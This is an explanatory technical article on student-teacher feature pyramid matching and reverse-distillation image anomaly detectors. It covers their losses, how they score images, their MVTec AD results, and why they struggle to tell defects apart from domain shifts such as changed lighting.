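# Student-teacher and reverse-distillation anomaly detectors: how they flag unfamiliar images and where they fail under domain shift

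## What these detectors are asked to detect

An image anomaly detector learns from examples what normal images of some kind look like, then scores each new image by how far it departs from them. In industrial inspection, a typical use, the examples show sound products, and a high score indicates a possible defect. Student-teacher detectors do this with two neural networks. The teacher has already been trained on a large, general collection of photographs, and its weights stay fixed. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features, but only on normal images. A large mismatch between their features on a new image is a sign that it is unlike the normal images used to train the student.

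There are two main designs. *Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching for Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the student the same architecture as the teacher and compares their features at several layers. *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding* (Deng and Li, 2022) has the student reconstruct the teacher's features from a compressed version of them. Both designs rely on the student failing to reproduce the teacher's features for unfamiliar images, but neither defines which kinds of unfamiliar image should raise an alarm.

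### Why the training images are all normal

A normal image is one the detector should accept. An anomaly is an image, or a region of one, that differs from normal images in a way the user cares about. For a maker of metal nuts, a scratch is an anomaly. An undamaged nut lying wrong side up is also an anomaly if the next machine on the line needs it the other way up.

Training a detector on both normal and anomalous images is difficult because anomalies are hard to collect. *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset* (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021) points out that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defective parts as possible, so images of defects are scarce, while images of good parts are very easy to get. Often nobody knows in advance which defects will occur. Even when a few defect images exist, the paper advises against using them to set the alarm threshold, since a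 threshold that suits the known defects may do badly on others.

The detector never sees a defect during training. It learns what good nuts look like in its training images, but those images don't show which differences would matter to the user.

### Pretrained features and distillation

A neural network for images is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The usual teacher is a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers. The detector uses the outputs of the teacher's intermediate layers and ignores its final classification, so it doesn't matter that ImageNet's categories have little to do with metal nuts.

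The output of such a layer is a feature map, a grid of vectors that each describe the patch of image around their position. For a 256-by-256-pixel image, the first main block of ResNet-18 produces a 64-by-64 grid with 64 numbers in each vector, and the third block produces a 16-by-16 grid with 256 numbers in each. Early layers mostly capture colour, edges and texture, while later layers cover wider patches and capture more about shape and context. Deng and Li therefore interpret a mismatch in the early layers as a hint of a local flaw, and a mismatch in the later layers as a hint that something larger is out of place.

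Training one network to imitate another is called knowledge distillation, and its original purpose was quite different. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to squeeze a large, slow network into a small one that a company could afford to run. Their small network learned from the large network's full list of class probabilities instead of from the correct labels alone. A network computes those probabilities from raw class scores $z_i$ by

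$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that small differences among the wrong answers (this 2 looks a bit like a 3, that one a bit like a 7) become large enough to learn from. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network trained to match the large one made 74.

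Student-teacher anomaly detectors train the student to imitate the teacher's feature vectors rather than its class probabilities. In *Uninformed Students* (2019), Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues start with a pretrained teacher and a student with random initial weights. They show both networks only normal images and adjust the student until its feature vectors match the teacher's at every position. On a new image, the student should still match the teacher where the image resembles the training images, but it will probably get the vectors wrong in any region unlike them, because it was never trained on such regions. The size of the mismatch at each position forms the anomaly map, and the image score is a single number computed from the map, often its highest value.

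The "probably" in that argument matters. Distillation became popular because a student tends to pick up the teacher's behaviour beyond the examples it has practised on, but a detector needs the student not to do this. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, and the student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly once they had raised its bias towards answering "3", which had been far too low. When the student practised on only 7s and 8s, it misclassified just 13.2% of test images across all ten digits after a similar correction.

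Bergmann and colleagues used the same digits to illustrate the opposite outcome. Their students, trained on a single digit class, matched the teacher's features well on that class and poorly on the others. Both results can hold because Hinton's student only had to name the right digit, which it could do even if its internal features differed from the teacher's, whereas a detector measures that difference. Hinton's student also received hints about the missing digits through the probabilities. Still, nothing in the method guarantees that the student's features will differ from the teacher's on an unfamiliar image. Deng and Li call this expected difference a hypothesis and add that it does not always hold in practice.

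### Three unfamiliar pictures of a metal nut

Suppose a student has trained on pictures of good metal nuts, all taken under one lamp, and three new pictures arrive. The first shows a scratched nut. The second shows a screw where a nut should be. The third shows a good nut, but the picture is darker because the lamp has aged.

All three are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution than the training images. The scratched nut is a normal object with a defect, and such defects are usually confined to a small region. The screw belongs to a new class, and most of its image differs from the training images. Researchers often imitate this situation by taking a classification dataset and treating one class as normal and the rest as anomalies. The darker image shows domain shift, a change in how or where images are made (lighting, camera, background, hospital) that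 doesn't change what counts as normal. Images made under the training conditions are called source images, and those made under changed conditions are called shifted images.

The wider literature uses different terms for these cases. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a semantic shift, where new classes appear, from a covariate shift, where the classes stay the same and only the look of the images changes. The screw is a semantic shift and the dim lamp is a covariate shift. The scratch also counts as a covariate shift, because a scratched nut is still a nut. The scheme therefore doesn't separate damage to the part from a change in the light, which is the distinction an inspector of nuts most needs.

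Their survey does not need it because they define anomaly detection as taking place in a restricted setting, such as a single assembly line, where all normal images come from the same covariate distribution. Deng and Li explicitly assume that normal images in training and testing follow one distribution, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) images count as anomalies. This is harmless while the lamp stays the same, but once it changes, a good nut counts as an anomaly under this definition.

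### Two users, opposite wishes

Whether that is a mistake depends on who is using the detector.

An input monitor guards another system, such as a network that steers a vehicle, and should raise an alarm whenever the input is unlike what that system was built for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that engineers argue a system is safe under stated operating conditions, and that this argument no longer holds outside them. One of their examples is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The monitor should flag this change even if nothing is wrong with the road.

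In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It is much simpler than a student-teacher detector. It computes four properties of each picture (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the picture if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. When they altered the brightness of the test pictures at the mildest of three levels, the monitor rejected about 81% of them. In 57 of every 100 altered pictures, it rejected a correct answer. This is partly by design, since the monitor assesses only the picture and not whether the network can handle it. Dario and colleagues argue that the high rejection rate is acceptable because such corruptions are rare, but they also conclude that the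 monitors they tested still reject too much for safety-critical use.

Defect inspection requires the opposite. If the lamp dims slightly, the detector should still accept good nuts and reject scratched ones. A detector that rejects every nut until someone replaces the lamp is useless for inspection, even though the images have changed.

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, draw the line between the two aims. Rejecting inputs that come from elsewhere is OOD detection. Telling normal from anomalous correctly even when the images come from elsewhere is OOD generalization, and that is the problem they set themselves. They state the goal as a condition on the score $f$: for every normal test image $x_i$ and every anomalous test image $x_j$, whether source or shifted,

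$$f(x_i) < f(x_j)$$

This is a strict demand. The good nut under the dim lamp must score lower than a scratched nut under either lamp, even though the detector has trained only on normal source images.

Neither aim is correct in general. Yang and colleagues offer a workable rule that a detector should reject the inputs to which the model behind it cannot, or should not, generalize. They expect an ordinary image classifier to cope with a change of style, but say that a high-risk application such as medical image classification may do better to reject anything that departs from its training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) favors tolerating changes of style. It reports that leading OOD detectors rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, and that a simple model of low-level image statistics detects such a shift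 almost perfectly. If that holds for images of nuts, an engineer who only wants to know whether the lamp has dimmed has little need for a student-teacher detector. It is harder to detect a scratch while ignoring the change in lighting.

### AUROC, and how the aim changes it

Most experiments on these detectors report one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of anomalies that score above each possible threshold against the share of normal images that do. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. A value of 1.0 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal image, and random scores would give 0.5.

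With four images one can work it out by hand. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Image score | Input monitor should | Defect inspector should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good nut, usual lamp | 0.2 | accept | accept |
| Scratched nut, usual lamp | 0.4 | flag | flag |
| Good nut, dim lamp | 0.5 | flag | accept |
| Scratched nut, dim lamp | 0.7 | flag | flag |

For the defect inspector, two images are anomalies and two are normal, which makes four pairs. The scratched nut at 0.7 scores higher than both good nuts, while the scratched nut at 0.4 scores higher than the good nut at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.5. The anomaly has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. For the input monitor, only the first image is acceptable, and the other three all score higher, so the AUROC is 1.0. Because the same detector and scores produce both results, an AUROC means little without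 knowing which images the experimenters counted as normal.

### The MVTec AD dataset

Most of the early evidence for both designs comes from one image dataset, MVTec AD, which the machine-vision company MVTec published in 2019. *SwinAD* (July 2026) still lists it among the most widely used benchmarks in the field. It has 15 product categories: five textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten objects, such as bottles, screws and metal nuts. Each category has its own training set, and researchers usually train a separate detector for each one.

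The 3,629 training images are all normal, with between 60 (toothbrushes) and 391 (hazelnuts) per category. Of the 1,725 test images, 467 are normal and 1,258 show defects, of 73 types. The metal nut category, for example, has 220 training images, 22 normal test images and 93 defective ones, in which the nut is bent, discoloured, flipped or scratched. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand, trying to imitate real production faults, and marked each one pixel by pixel so that researchers can check whether a detector locates the defect as well as whether it flags the image. The marked areas cover about 2.7% of all test pixels. Defective images make up nearly three quarters of the test set, a far higher share than a working factory would see.

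Bergmann and colleagues photographed the MVTec AD images under tightly controlled illumination, though they deliberately varied it for some objects. The test set was not designed to measure how detectors perform when conditions change after training. A detector can score close to 1.0 on it by catching scratches and bends, but that score gives almost no indication of how the detector would judge a good nut under a dimmer lamp. MVTec has since published a successor, MVTec AD 2, and says that its test images include lighting conditions not necessarily present in the training images. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition built on the new dataset, lists underexposure among these conditions.

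## Student-teacher feature pyramid matching

The first student-teacher detector, *Uninformed Students*, used several students, although one is enough. Bergmann and colleagues built a small teacher by training it to imitate a ResNet-18 on patches cropped from ImageNet photographs. For every pixel, the teacher outputs a vector of 128 numbers that describes the square patch around that pixel. For each MVTec AD category, they trained three students, starting from different random weights, to reproduce these vectors on normal images. At each pixel, the anomaly map adds the squared distance between the teacher's vector and the students' average vector to the spread of the students' vectors around that average, after rescaling both to a common range. The spread helps because students trained on the same normal images should agree on such images and may disagree on anything else. The best patch size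 depended on the defect. With patches 17 pixels wide, the detector traced a small scratch on a capsule but struggled with a missing imprint, while with larger patches it handled the missing imprint but struggled with the scratch. Bergmann and colleagues therefore trained a separate teacher and three students for each of three patch sizes, for a total of nine students per category, and averaged the maps.

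Salehi, Sadjadi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiresolution Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection*, went back to a single student and trained it to match the teacher at four layers. The teacher is VGG-16, an older classification network, and the loss penalizes differences in both the size and the direction of the features. They made the student smaller than the teacher, arguing that surplus filters only pick up features that normal and anomalous images share. On MVTec AD, the smaller student did about 3 points better than one of equal size. They also removed the student's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because when the training images look much alike, a student with biases can match the teacher by producing the same output for every image. To locate defects, they calculated how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Their image AUROC was 0.877 and their pixel-level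 AUROC was 0.907. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built on this method in *Contrastive Knowledge Distillation for Anomaly Detection in Multi-Illumination/Focus Display Images* to find tiny defects in display panels.

### How STFPM trains its student

Student-teacher feature pyramid matching (STFPM) also compares a single student with the teacher at several depths, but position by position. The "pyramid" is the stack of feature maps, which shrink from one block of the network to the next. Wang and colleagues pair a ResNet-18 teacher with a ResNet-18 student that starts from random weights.

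STFPM uses the same architecture for the student and teacher so that the student loses as little of the teacher's information as possible, which is the opposite of Salehi and colleagues' reasoning. Neither paper settles the matter. Salehi and colleagues compared student sizes only within their own VGG-based detector, and the STFPM ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) vary the blocks, the teacher's pretraining and the number of training images, but not the student's size.

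A student with the teacher's architecture could in principle become an exact copy of it. If it started with the teacher's weights, the mismatch would be zero on every image, including images of defects, leaving no error to train on. Barusco, Borsatti and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTS*, encountered this problem in a detector derived from STFPM, in which the student is the teacher plus a few small trainable modules. When they set the modules' output weights to zero, the student matched the teacher exactly and training stalled. Random initial weights avoid that starting point, but the student may still learn to copy the teacher on anomalies.

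ResNet-18 has an opening convolution followed by four main blocks. Wang and colleagues count the opening convolution as block 1, so the main blocks are blocks 2 to 5. STFPM compares the outputs of blocks 2, 3 and 4, whose grids shrink from 64 by 64 positions at block 2 to 16 by 16 at block 4.

At each position $(i,j)$ of block $l$, both networks produce a feature vector, $F_t$ for the teacher and $F_s$ for the student. STFPM first divides each vector by its own length, so that both have length 1, and then takes half the squared distance between them:

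$$\ell^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \hat F_t - \hat F_s \right\|^2, \qquad \hat F = \frac{F}{\|F\|}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, $(3,4)$ for the teacher and $(4,3)$ for the student. Both have length 5, so normalizing them gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. The difference is $(-0.2, 0.2)$, its squared length is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$, and half of that is 0.04.

This is the same as one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Multiplying out the square gives

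$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat F_t\|^2 + \|\hat F_s\|^2 - 2\,\hat F_t \cdot \hat F_s\right) = 1 - \hat F_t \cdot \hat F_s$$

because both lengths are 1, and the dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine. In the example it is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, which again leaves 0.04. The outputs of ResNet blocks are never negative, so two vectors can be at most a right angle apart and the loss stays between 0 and 1.

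STFPM compares only the directions of the student's and teacher's feature vectors, so a student that produced $(30,40)$ where the teacher has $(3,4)$ would have a loss of zero. If a dimmer lamp weakened every feature in a vector by the same factor in both networks, the anomaly score would not change, but dimming rarely affects features so uniformly in a network with many layers.

Salehi and colleagues had tried a loss based only on direction and found that it did worse on subtle defects than one based on squared distance. But they calculated a single direction for a whole layer, with the values from all positions joined into one vector. A scratch that changes a handful of positions barely changes that vector's direction. STFPM measures the angle separately at every position, which is probably why it doesn't need to compare vector lengths.

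Wang and colleagues average the loss over all positions in a block and add up the three averages, so each block has equal weight even though block 2 has 16 times as many positions as block 4. They hold back a fifth of each category's training images, train the student on the rest for 100 passes, and keep the version with the lowest loss on the held-back images. Those images are normal too, so no defect influences the choice. In a plot for one defective image after training, the student's and teacher's vectors are close together in the normal regions and further apart in the defect, as the method requires.

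### From three feature maps to one score

When a new picture arrives, STFPM calculates the same loss at every position, which gives three small anomaly maps. It enlarges each one to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, filling in the values between grid positions smoothly, and then multiplies the three maps pixel by pixel:

$$\Omega(J) = \prod_{l=1}^{3} \text{Upsample}\;\Omega^{l}(J)$$

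Here $J$ is the new image and $\Omega^l$ is the map from the $l$-th of the three blocks. The image score is the highest value in $\Omega$. Wang and colleagues justify using the maximum by noting that the task defines an image as anomalous if any pixel in it is.

Multiplication favours pixels where all three blocks disagree with the teacher. The values below are invented.

| Pixel | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Product |
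|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound metal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| Grain in the background | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00016 |
| Scratch | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

The grain has the largest single mismatch, but the scratch scores 50 times higher. If STFPM added the maps instead of multiplying them, the scores would be much closer, at 0.44 for the grain and 0.60 for the scratch. Wang and colleagues observed that maps from the early blocks outline a defect precisely but tend to include background noise, while maps from the later blocks pick out large anomalous regions. Multiplying the maps keeps the regions that all the blocks flag, but it nearly erases a defect that only one block detects. It also changes how the score responds to domain shift.

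Using the maximum of the anomaly map as the image score has a weakness: the score depends on a single pixel out of 65,536. When Barusco and colleagues instead averaged the top 1% of values in their own detector's maps, image AUROC rose by 1 to 2 points.

### Results on MVTec AD

Wang and colleagues trained a separate student for each of the 15 categories and report an average image AUROC of 0.955. Their pixel AUROC, which compares defective and normal pixels in the same way, was 0.970.

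The third measure is per-region overlap (PRO). For a given threshold, one calculates the share of each marked defect region that scores above it and averages these shares, so a small scratch counts as much as a large stain. One repeats this at lower thresholds until 30% of the normal pixels also score above the threshold. PRO is the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that 1.0 is perfect. STFPM reached 0.921.

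These figures are from 2021, and newer detectors reach an image AUROC of up to 0.99. Even then, the lead was narrow. PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian distribution to pretrained features, had an image AUROC of 0.953, although with a larger network than ResNet-18. The lead over the earlier student-teacher detector was also smaller than Wang and colleagues reported. They compared their region-overlap score of 0.921 with the 0.857 that Bergmann and colleagues obtained using a single patch size of 65 pixels. With all three patch sizes combined, the older detector had scored 0.914. Feature pyramid matching therefore improved accuracy only slightly, and its larger advantage was simplicity, since it uses one student instead of nine and one pass through each network.

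Some categories scored well below the average. The region overlap was 0.945 for metal nuts but only 0.695 for transistors. Bergmann and colleagues' method also did poorly on transistors, though its score rose from 0.540 to 0.701 as the patches grew from 17 to 65 pixels. This suggests that many transistor defects show only in a wider view of the part.

Attempts to reproduce these results have had mixed success. Akcay, Ameln and colleagues (2022) introduced an open-source library of anomaly detectors in *Anomalib* and reran STFPM on all 15 categories, obtaining an image AUROC of 0.853 and a pixel AUROC of 0.891. The image AUROC was 0.984 for metal nuts but close to chance for pills (0.492) and screws (0.550). For toothbrushes the pixel AUROC was 0.148, which means that a normal pixel scored higher than a defective one in about 85% of pairs. Wang and colleagues had reported 0.989 for the same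 category, and a gap that large looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the method. The capsule results also suggest a training problem. The 2022 rerun had an image AUROC of 0.717, while Suslov's *stfpm_mvtec_capsule*, a published model trained with the same library, reaches 0.954. The method has hardly changed, as the documentation of Anomalib's *STFPM* still lists ResNet-18, the same three blocks and the product of the maps as defaults. A difference of a few points between two published STFPM results may therefore reflect only the training run.

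STFPM also does much worse when a single student covers every product. Barusco and colleagues trained one on all 15 categories together, with a larger teacher, and its image AUROC was only 0.78, though its pixel AUROC was still 0.95. They note that pixel AUROC is generally poor at distinguishing between detectors, so a high value is weak evidence that a detector will classify whole images correctly.

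### Which blocks to compare, and how many images to train on

Wang and colleagues tested single blocks and combinations of neighbouring ones.

| Blocks compared | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.808 | 0.915 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.953 | 0.897 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.860 | 0.504 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.886 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.955 | 0.970 | 0.921 |
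| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.949 | 0.969 | 0.886 |

Among single blocks, the middle ones perform best. Block 5 is particularly bad at locating defects, partly because its grid has only 8 by 8 positions, each corresponding to 32 by 32 pixels. It is also closest to the teacher's final classification, so its features may reflect ImageNet's categories more than the surface of a nut.

Adding a block can worsen image-level detection. Block 3 alone has an image AUROC of 0.917, and adding block 2 lowers it to 0.849, while the pixel AUROC barely changes. The likely reason is that block 2 adds background noise and an image's score is the maximum of its pixel scores. The noise affects too few pixels to matter for the pixel AUROC, but one noisy pixel is enough to rank a normal image above a defective one. Adding block 4 as well raises the image AUROC above 0.917.

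The table has no result for blocks 3 and 4 without block 2, but Barusco and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their own detector. Dropping the earliest of three layers raised the image AUROC from 0.87 to 0.88, whereas dropping the latest lowered it by 8 points. This suggests that block 4 contributes most of the improvement from combining blocks, but their detector differs from STFPM in several ways, so the result doesn't prove that STFPM would do better without block 2.

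The amount of training data also affects the two kinds of AUROC differently. With 10% of the training images, STFPM had an image AUROC of 0.907 and a pixel AUROC of 0.967. With 5%, which is 11 pictures for metal nuts and three for toothbrushes, the figures were 0.871 and 0.961. The pixel AUROC stayed close to the 0.970 reached with the full training set. A smaller training set covers less of the normal variation among good parts, so a harmless mark is more likely to produce the highest value in the map.

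STFPM still coped with small training sets far better than SPADE, which stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the nearest ones. SPADE's image AUROC was 0.782 with 5% of the images and 0.797 with 10%. Wang and colleagues also say that STFPM outperforms the earlier student-teacher detector with only 10% of the images. STFPM's region overlap in that test was 0.913, which beats the earlier detector's version with a single patch size but is just below the 0.914 of its version with three.

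### What the teacher's features register

For their last ablation, Wang and colleagues kept the method and swapped the pictures on which the teacher had learned to classify.

| Teacher trained on | Image AUROC | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.619 | 0.759 |
| SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) | 0.796 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.826 | 0.931 |
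| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 0.835 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet | 0.955 | 0.970 |

Every student trained on the same normal images from MVTec AD with the same loss, but each learned to match a teacher trained on a different dataset. Image AUROC ranged from not far above chance to 0.955. The kind of images the teacher trained on seems to matter more than the classes it learned. MNIST and SVHN both have the ten digits as their classes, but SVHN consists of colour photographs, and the student with the SVHN teacher scored almost 18 points higher. Going from 10 classes of small photographs to 100 added less than one point.

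The student learns to reproduce the teacher's feature vectors. If those vectors are the same for brown metal as for grey, then at a brown stain on an otherwise good nut the teacher outputs exactly what it outputs on a clean nut, which is what the student has learned to produce. The student also receives the image, so its own vector could still change at the stain, but nothing trained it to respond to colour in a way the teacher doesn't, and any mismatch would be an accident. In practice, the detector can flag only differences that change the teacher's features. Nothing in training on grey digits required the teacher to distinguish brown from grey, or a scratch from the grain of the metal.

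A teacher with features fine enough to register a faint scratch, on the other hand, will probably register a change of lamp as well.

Heckler, König and Bergmann (2023), in *Exploring the Importance of Pretrained Feature Extractors for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, found a similar dependence with teachers that had all learned from ImageNet. They ran AsymST, a later student-teacher detector, with four pretrained networks and four layers from each, using one layer at a time. The best and worst choices differed by about 20 points in image AUROC and by 45 points in region overlap. The best layer for detecting a defect was often not the best for locating it, and the best layer also varied by product. With the ideal layer for each product, AsymST would have reached an image AUROC of 0.993, but finding that layer required the test set's labelled defects, which a factory starting with only good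 parts doesn't have.

Heckler and colleagues also varied the pretraining and reported the results for FastFlow, which models the distribution of a pretrained network's features. Random weights were not competitive. Most of the networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels did about as well as the usual classifier, which fits the pattern in Wang and colleagues' table.

One could also adapt the teacher to the products. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with an Enhanced Teacher for Student-Teacher Feature Pyramid Matching*, Zolfaghari and Sajedi (2025) briefly retrained the ImageNet teacher to classify the 15 MVTec AD categories before training the students. They report an image AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.955 for STFPM. However, they included some defective images in the retraining, and STFPM doesn't train on any.

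## Reverse distillation

An STFPM student has the same layers as its teacher and receives the same picture, so it can match the teacher on a scratch as well as it does on sound metal. Deng and Li blame missed anomalies on these two similarities. They accept that a smaller student, as in Salehi and colleagues' detector, helps somewhat, but argue that it is too weak to locate defects precisely. Their own student receives only a compressed version of the teacher's features and has to restore the originals, from deepest to shallowest. They call this reverse distillation because the student's shape and the order in which it produces features are both the reverse of the teacher's.

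### One picture's path through the network

The teacher is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a series of feature maps, each a smaller grid of longer vectors than the last. Deng and Li use WideResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. A module called the bottleneck combines three of the teacher's feature maps and compresses them into one small map, the code. The student is a decoder, which enlarges the code step by step. Training updates the bottleneck and the student together, but not the teacher.

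For a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a scratched nut, the sizes are as follows.

| Stage | Grid | Numbers per position | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 256 × 256 | 3 | 196,608 |
| Teacher's first main block | 64 × 64 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| Teacher's second main block | 32 × 32 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Teacher's third main block | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Code | 8 × 8 | 2,048 | 131,072 |

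The bottleneck works in two steps. The first, multi-scale feature fusion, shrinks the two larger maps to 16 by 16 with convolutions that halve the grid. It then stacks all three maps and mixes them. The second, one-class embedding, has the structure of a ResNet's fourth main block and halves the grid once more to produce the code.

The student then reverses the teacher's sequence of grid sizes, with a layer that doubles the grid wherever the teacher halves it. Its first block outputs a 16-by-16 map for comparison with the teacher's third block, and its last block outputs a 64-by-64 map for comparison with the teacher's first. If the method works, the teacher's features include the scratch, the student outputs the features of an unscratched nut, and the two sets of features differ along the scratch.

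The teacher has to stay fixed, because training both networks could reduce the mismatch by making the teacher's features trivial to restore. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried training the teacher as well in *ReContrast*. On retinal photographs, the loss soon fell to almost zero while the teacher's vectors at different positions became more alike. On MVTec AD, image AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.915.

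### The printed loss and the released code

At position $(h,w)$ of layer $k$, the mismatch between the teacher's vector $f_E$ and the student's vector $f_D$ is one minus their cosine, as in STFPM. With hats again marking vectors scaled to length 1, it is

$$M^k(h,w) = 1 - \hat f_E^{\,k}(h,w) \cdot \hat f_D^{\,k}(h,w)$$

The training loss in the paper averages this over each layer's positions and adds up the layers:

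$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{1}{H_k W_k} \sum_{h,w} M^k(h,w)$$

Guo and colleagues noticed that the code Deng and Li released joins all the vectors of a layer into one long vector and calculates a single cosine for the whole layer, whereas the printed loss compares the vectors at each position. Suppose a layer has two positions, the teacher's vector is $(3,4)$ at both, and the student produces $(3,4)$ at one and $(30,40)$ at the other. The student has the right direction at each position, so the printed loss is zero. The joined vectors are $(3,4,3,4)$ and $(3,4,30,40)$, whose cosine is about 0.77, so the loss in the code is about 0.23. The code therefore also trains the student to get the relative lengths of the vectors right, and it gives more weight to positions where the features are strong.

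Guo and colleagues measured an image AUROC of 0.953 with the printed loss and 0.989 with the loss in the released code. They found training with the printed loss very unstable and suggest that fitting one region can spoil the fit in another, though they say the mechanism may be more complicated. Anomalib's implementation of the detector follows the released code.

With the printed loss, reverse distillation scores about the same as STFPM's 0.955, so much of its advantage may come from the change of loss rather than from reversing the student. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same unstable run reached 0.976 at its best point before dropping back. Stopping it there, however, would have required labelled defects to test on.

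Salehi and colleagues' whole-layer direction loss did badly on subtle defects, but reverse distillation uses a whole-layer cosine loss only in training. On a new image, it calculates the mismatch at each position separately, so a few scratched positions can still stand out.

### From three maps to an image score

The detector enlarges the three maps to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, written $\Psi$, and adds them:

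$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \Psi(M^k)$$

It then smooths $S$ with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation 4 pixels and takes the maximum value as the image score. Deng and Li prefer the maximum to the average because averaging would give images with small defects scores that are too low. They assume that a normal image has no strong response anywhere in the map.

Adding the maps keeps a defect visible even when it appears in only one of them, whereas STFPM's multiplication can hide it. Adding also keeps more noise, some of which smoothing removes. Smoothing reduces a single-position mismatch to about a seventh of its height in the 64-by-64 map, but only to nearly two thirds in the 16-by-16 map. It therefore mostly suppresses isolated noise from the shallow layer, along with any defect small enough to resemble that noise. Anomalib supports both adding and multiplying the maps, and its reverse-distillation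 model adds them by default.

### Why the code should lose the scratch

Deng and Li treat an anomaly as a disturbance added to a normal pattern. Spelled out, their argument for the bottleneck has four premises:

1. The teacher's features at the scratch differ from its features on sound metal.
2. Normal nuts have such similar features that a compact code is enough to restore them.
3. The scratch disturbs those features in a way that doesn't survive the compression.
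4. From a code without the scratch, the student restores the features of a sound nut.

If all four hold, the teacher's features contain the scratch and the student's don't, so the mismatch is large where the scratch is.

Training on normal images directly supports only the second premise, since a low loss means the student can restore normal features from the code. The fourth is plausible once the third holds, because a code without the scratch resembles the codes the student trained on. The first depends on the teacher, which training doesn't change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking the Potential of Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection* that this premise can fail for a small defect, when normal pixels fill most of the patch that a feature vector describes.

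The third premise is the weak one. Suppose the teacher's vectors had two numbers that were always equal on good nuts, as in $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. At a scratch, the teacher outputs $(3,1)$. A bottleneck that keeps only the average would store 2, the student would restore $(2,2)$, and the mismatch would be about 0.11. A bottleneck with room for two numbers could store $(3,1)$, and the student could restore it with no mismatch. Both versions have zero loss on good nuts, so training does not favor the one that detects scratches.

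The real code holds a fourteenth as many numbers as the teacher's three maps together, but two thirds as many as the picture itself. This count doesn't measure how much information the code carries, but size alone clearly doesn't force the scratch out. Liu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck essentially only downsamples the features, and that even a student trained on normal images may be flexible enough to restore abnormal ones. Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection*, likewise object that no part of the training loss penalizes the bottleneck for passing on abnormal information. Deng and Li say in their abstract that the code drops anomalies, but in describing the method they say only that the bottleneck is likely to discard them.

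One can write down an objective that would fill the gap. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, describe a later detector with the same sequence of encoder, bottleneck and decoder, and they state its aim as

$$\max\; I(z;\hat F \mid \text{normal images}) - \beta\, I(z;F \mid \text{all images})$$

Here $z$ is the code, $F$ the teacher's features and $\hat F$ the student's. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards a code that lets the student restore normal images. The second penalizes a code for carrying information about any image, including anomalous ones. Normal images alone are not enough to calculate the second term, and reverse distillation has only the bottleneck's limited size to stand in for it. Guo and colleagues (2025) use dropout as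 an indirect substitute, setting random parts of the bottleneck to zero during training. *SwinAD* does the same because its decoder otherwise tends to copy the encoder.

### Why there are no skip connections

Networks that rebuild an image from a small code usually have skip connections, direct links that carry fine detail from an encoder layer to the matching decoder layer. Deng and Li leave them out because they would pass information about the anomaly to the student. In the extreme case, a link from the teacher's first block to the student's last would give the student the same features it has to restore. The student could then minimize its training loss by copying those features, and it would also copy the features of a scratch.

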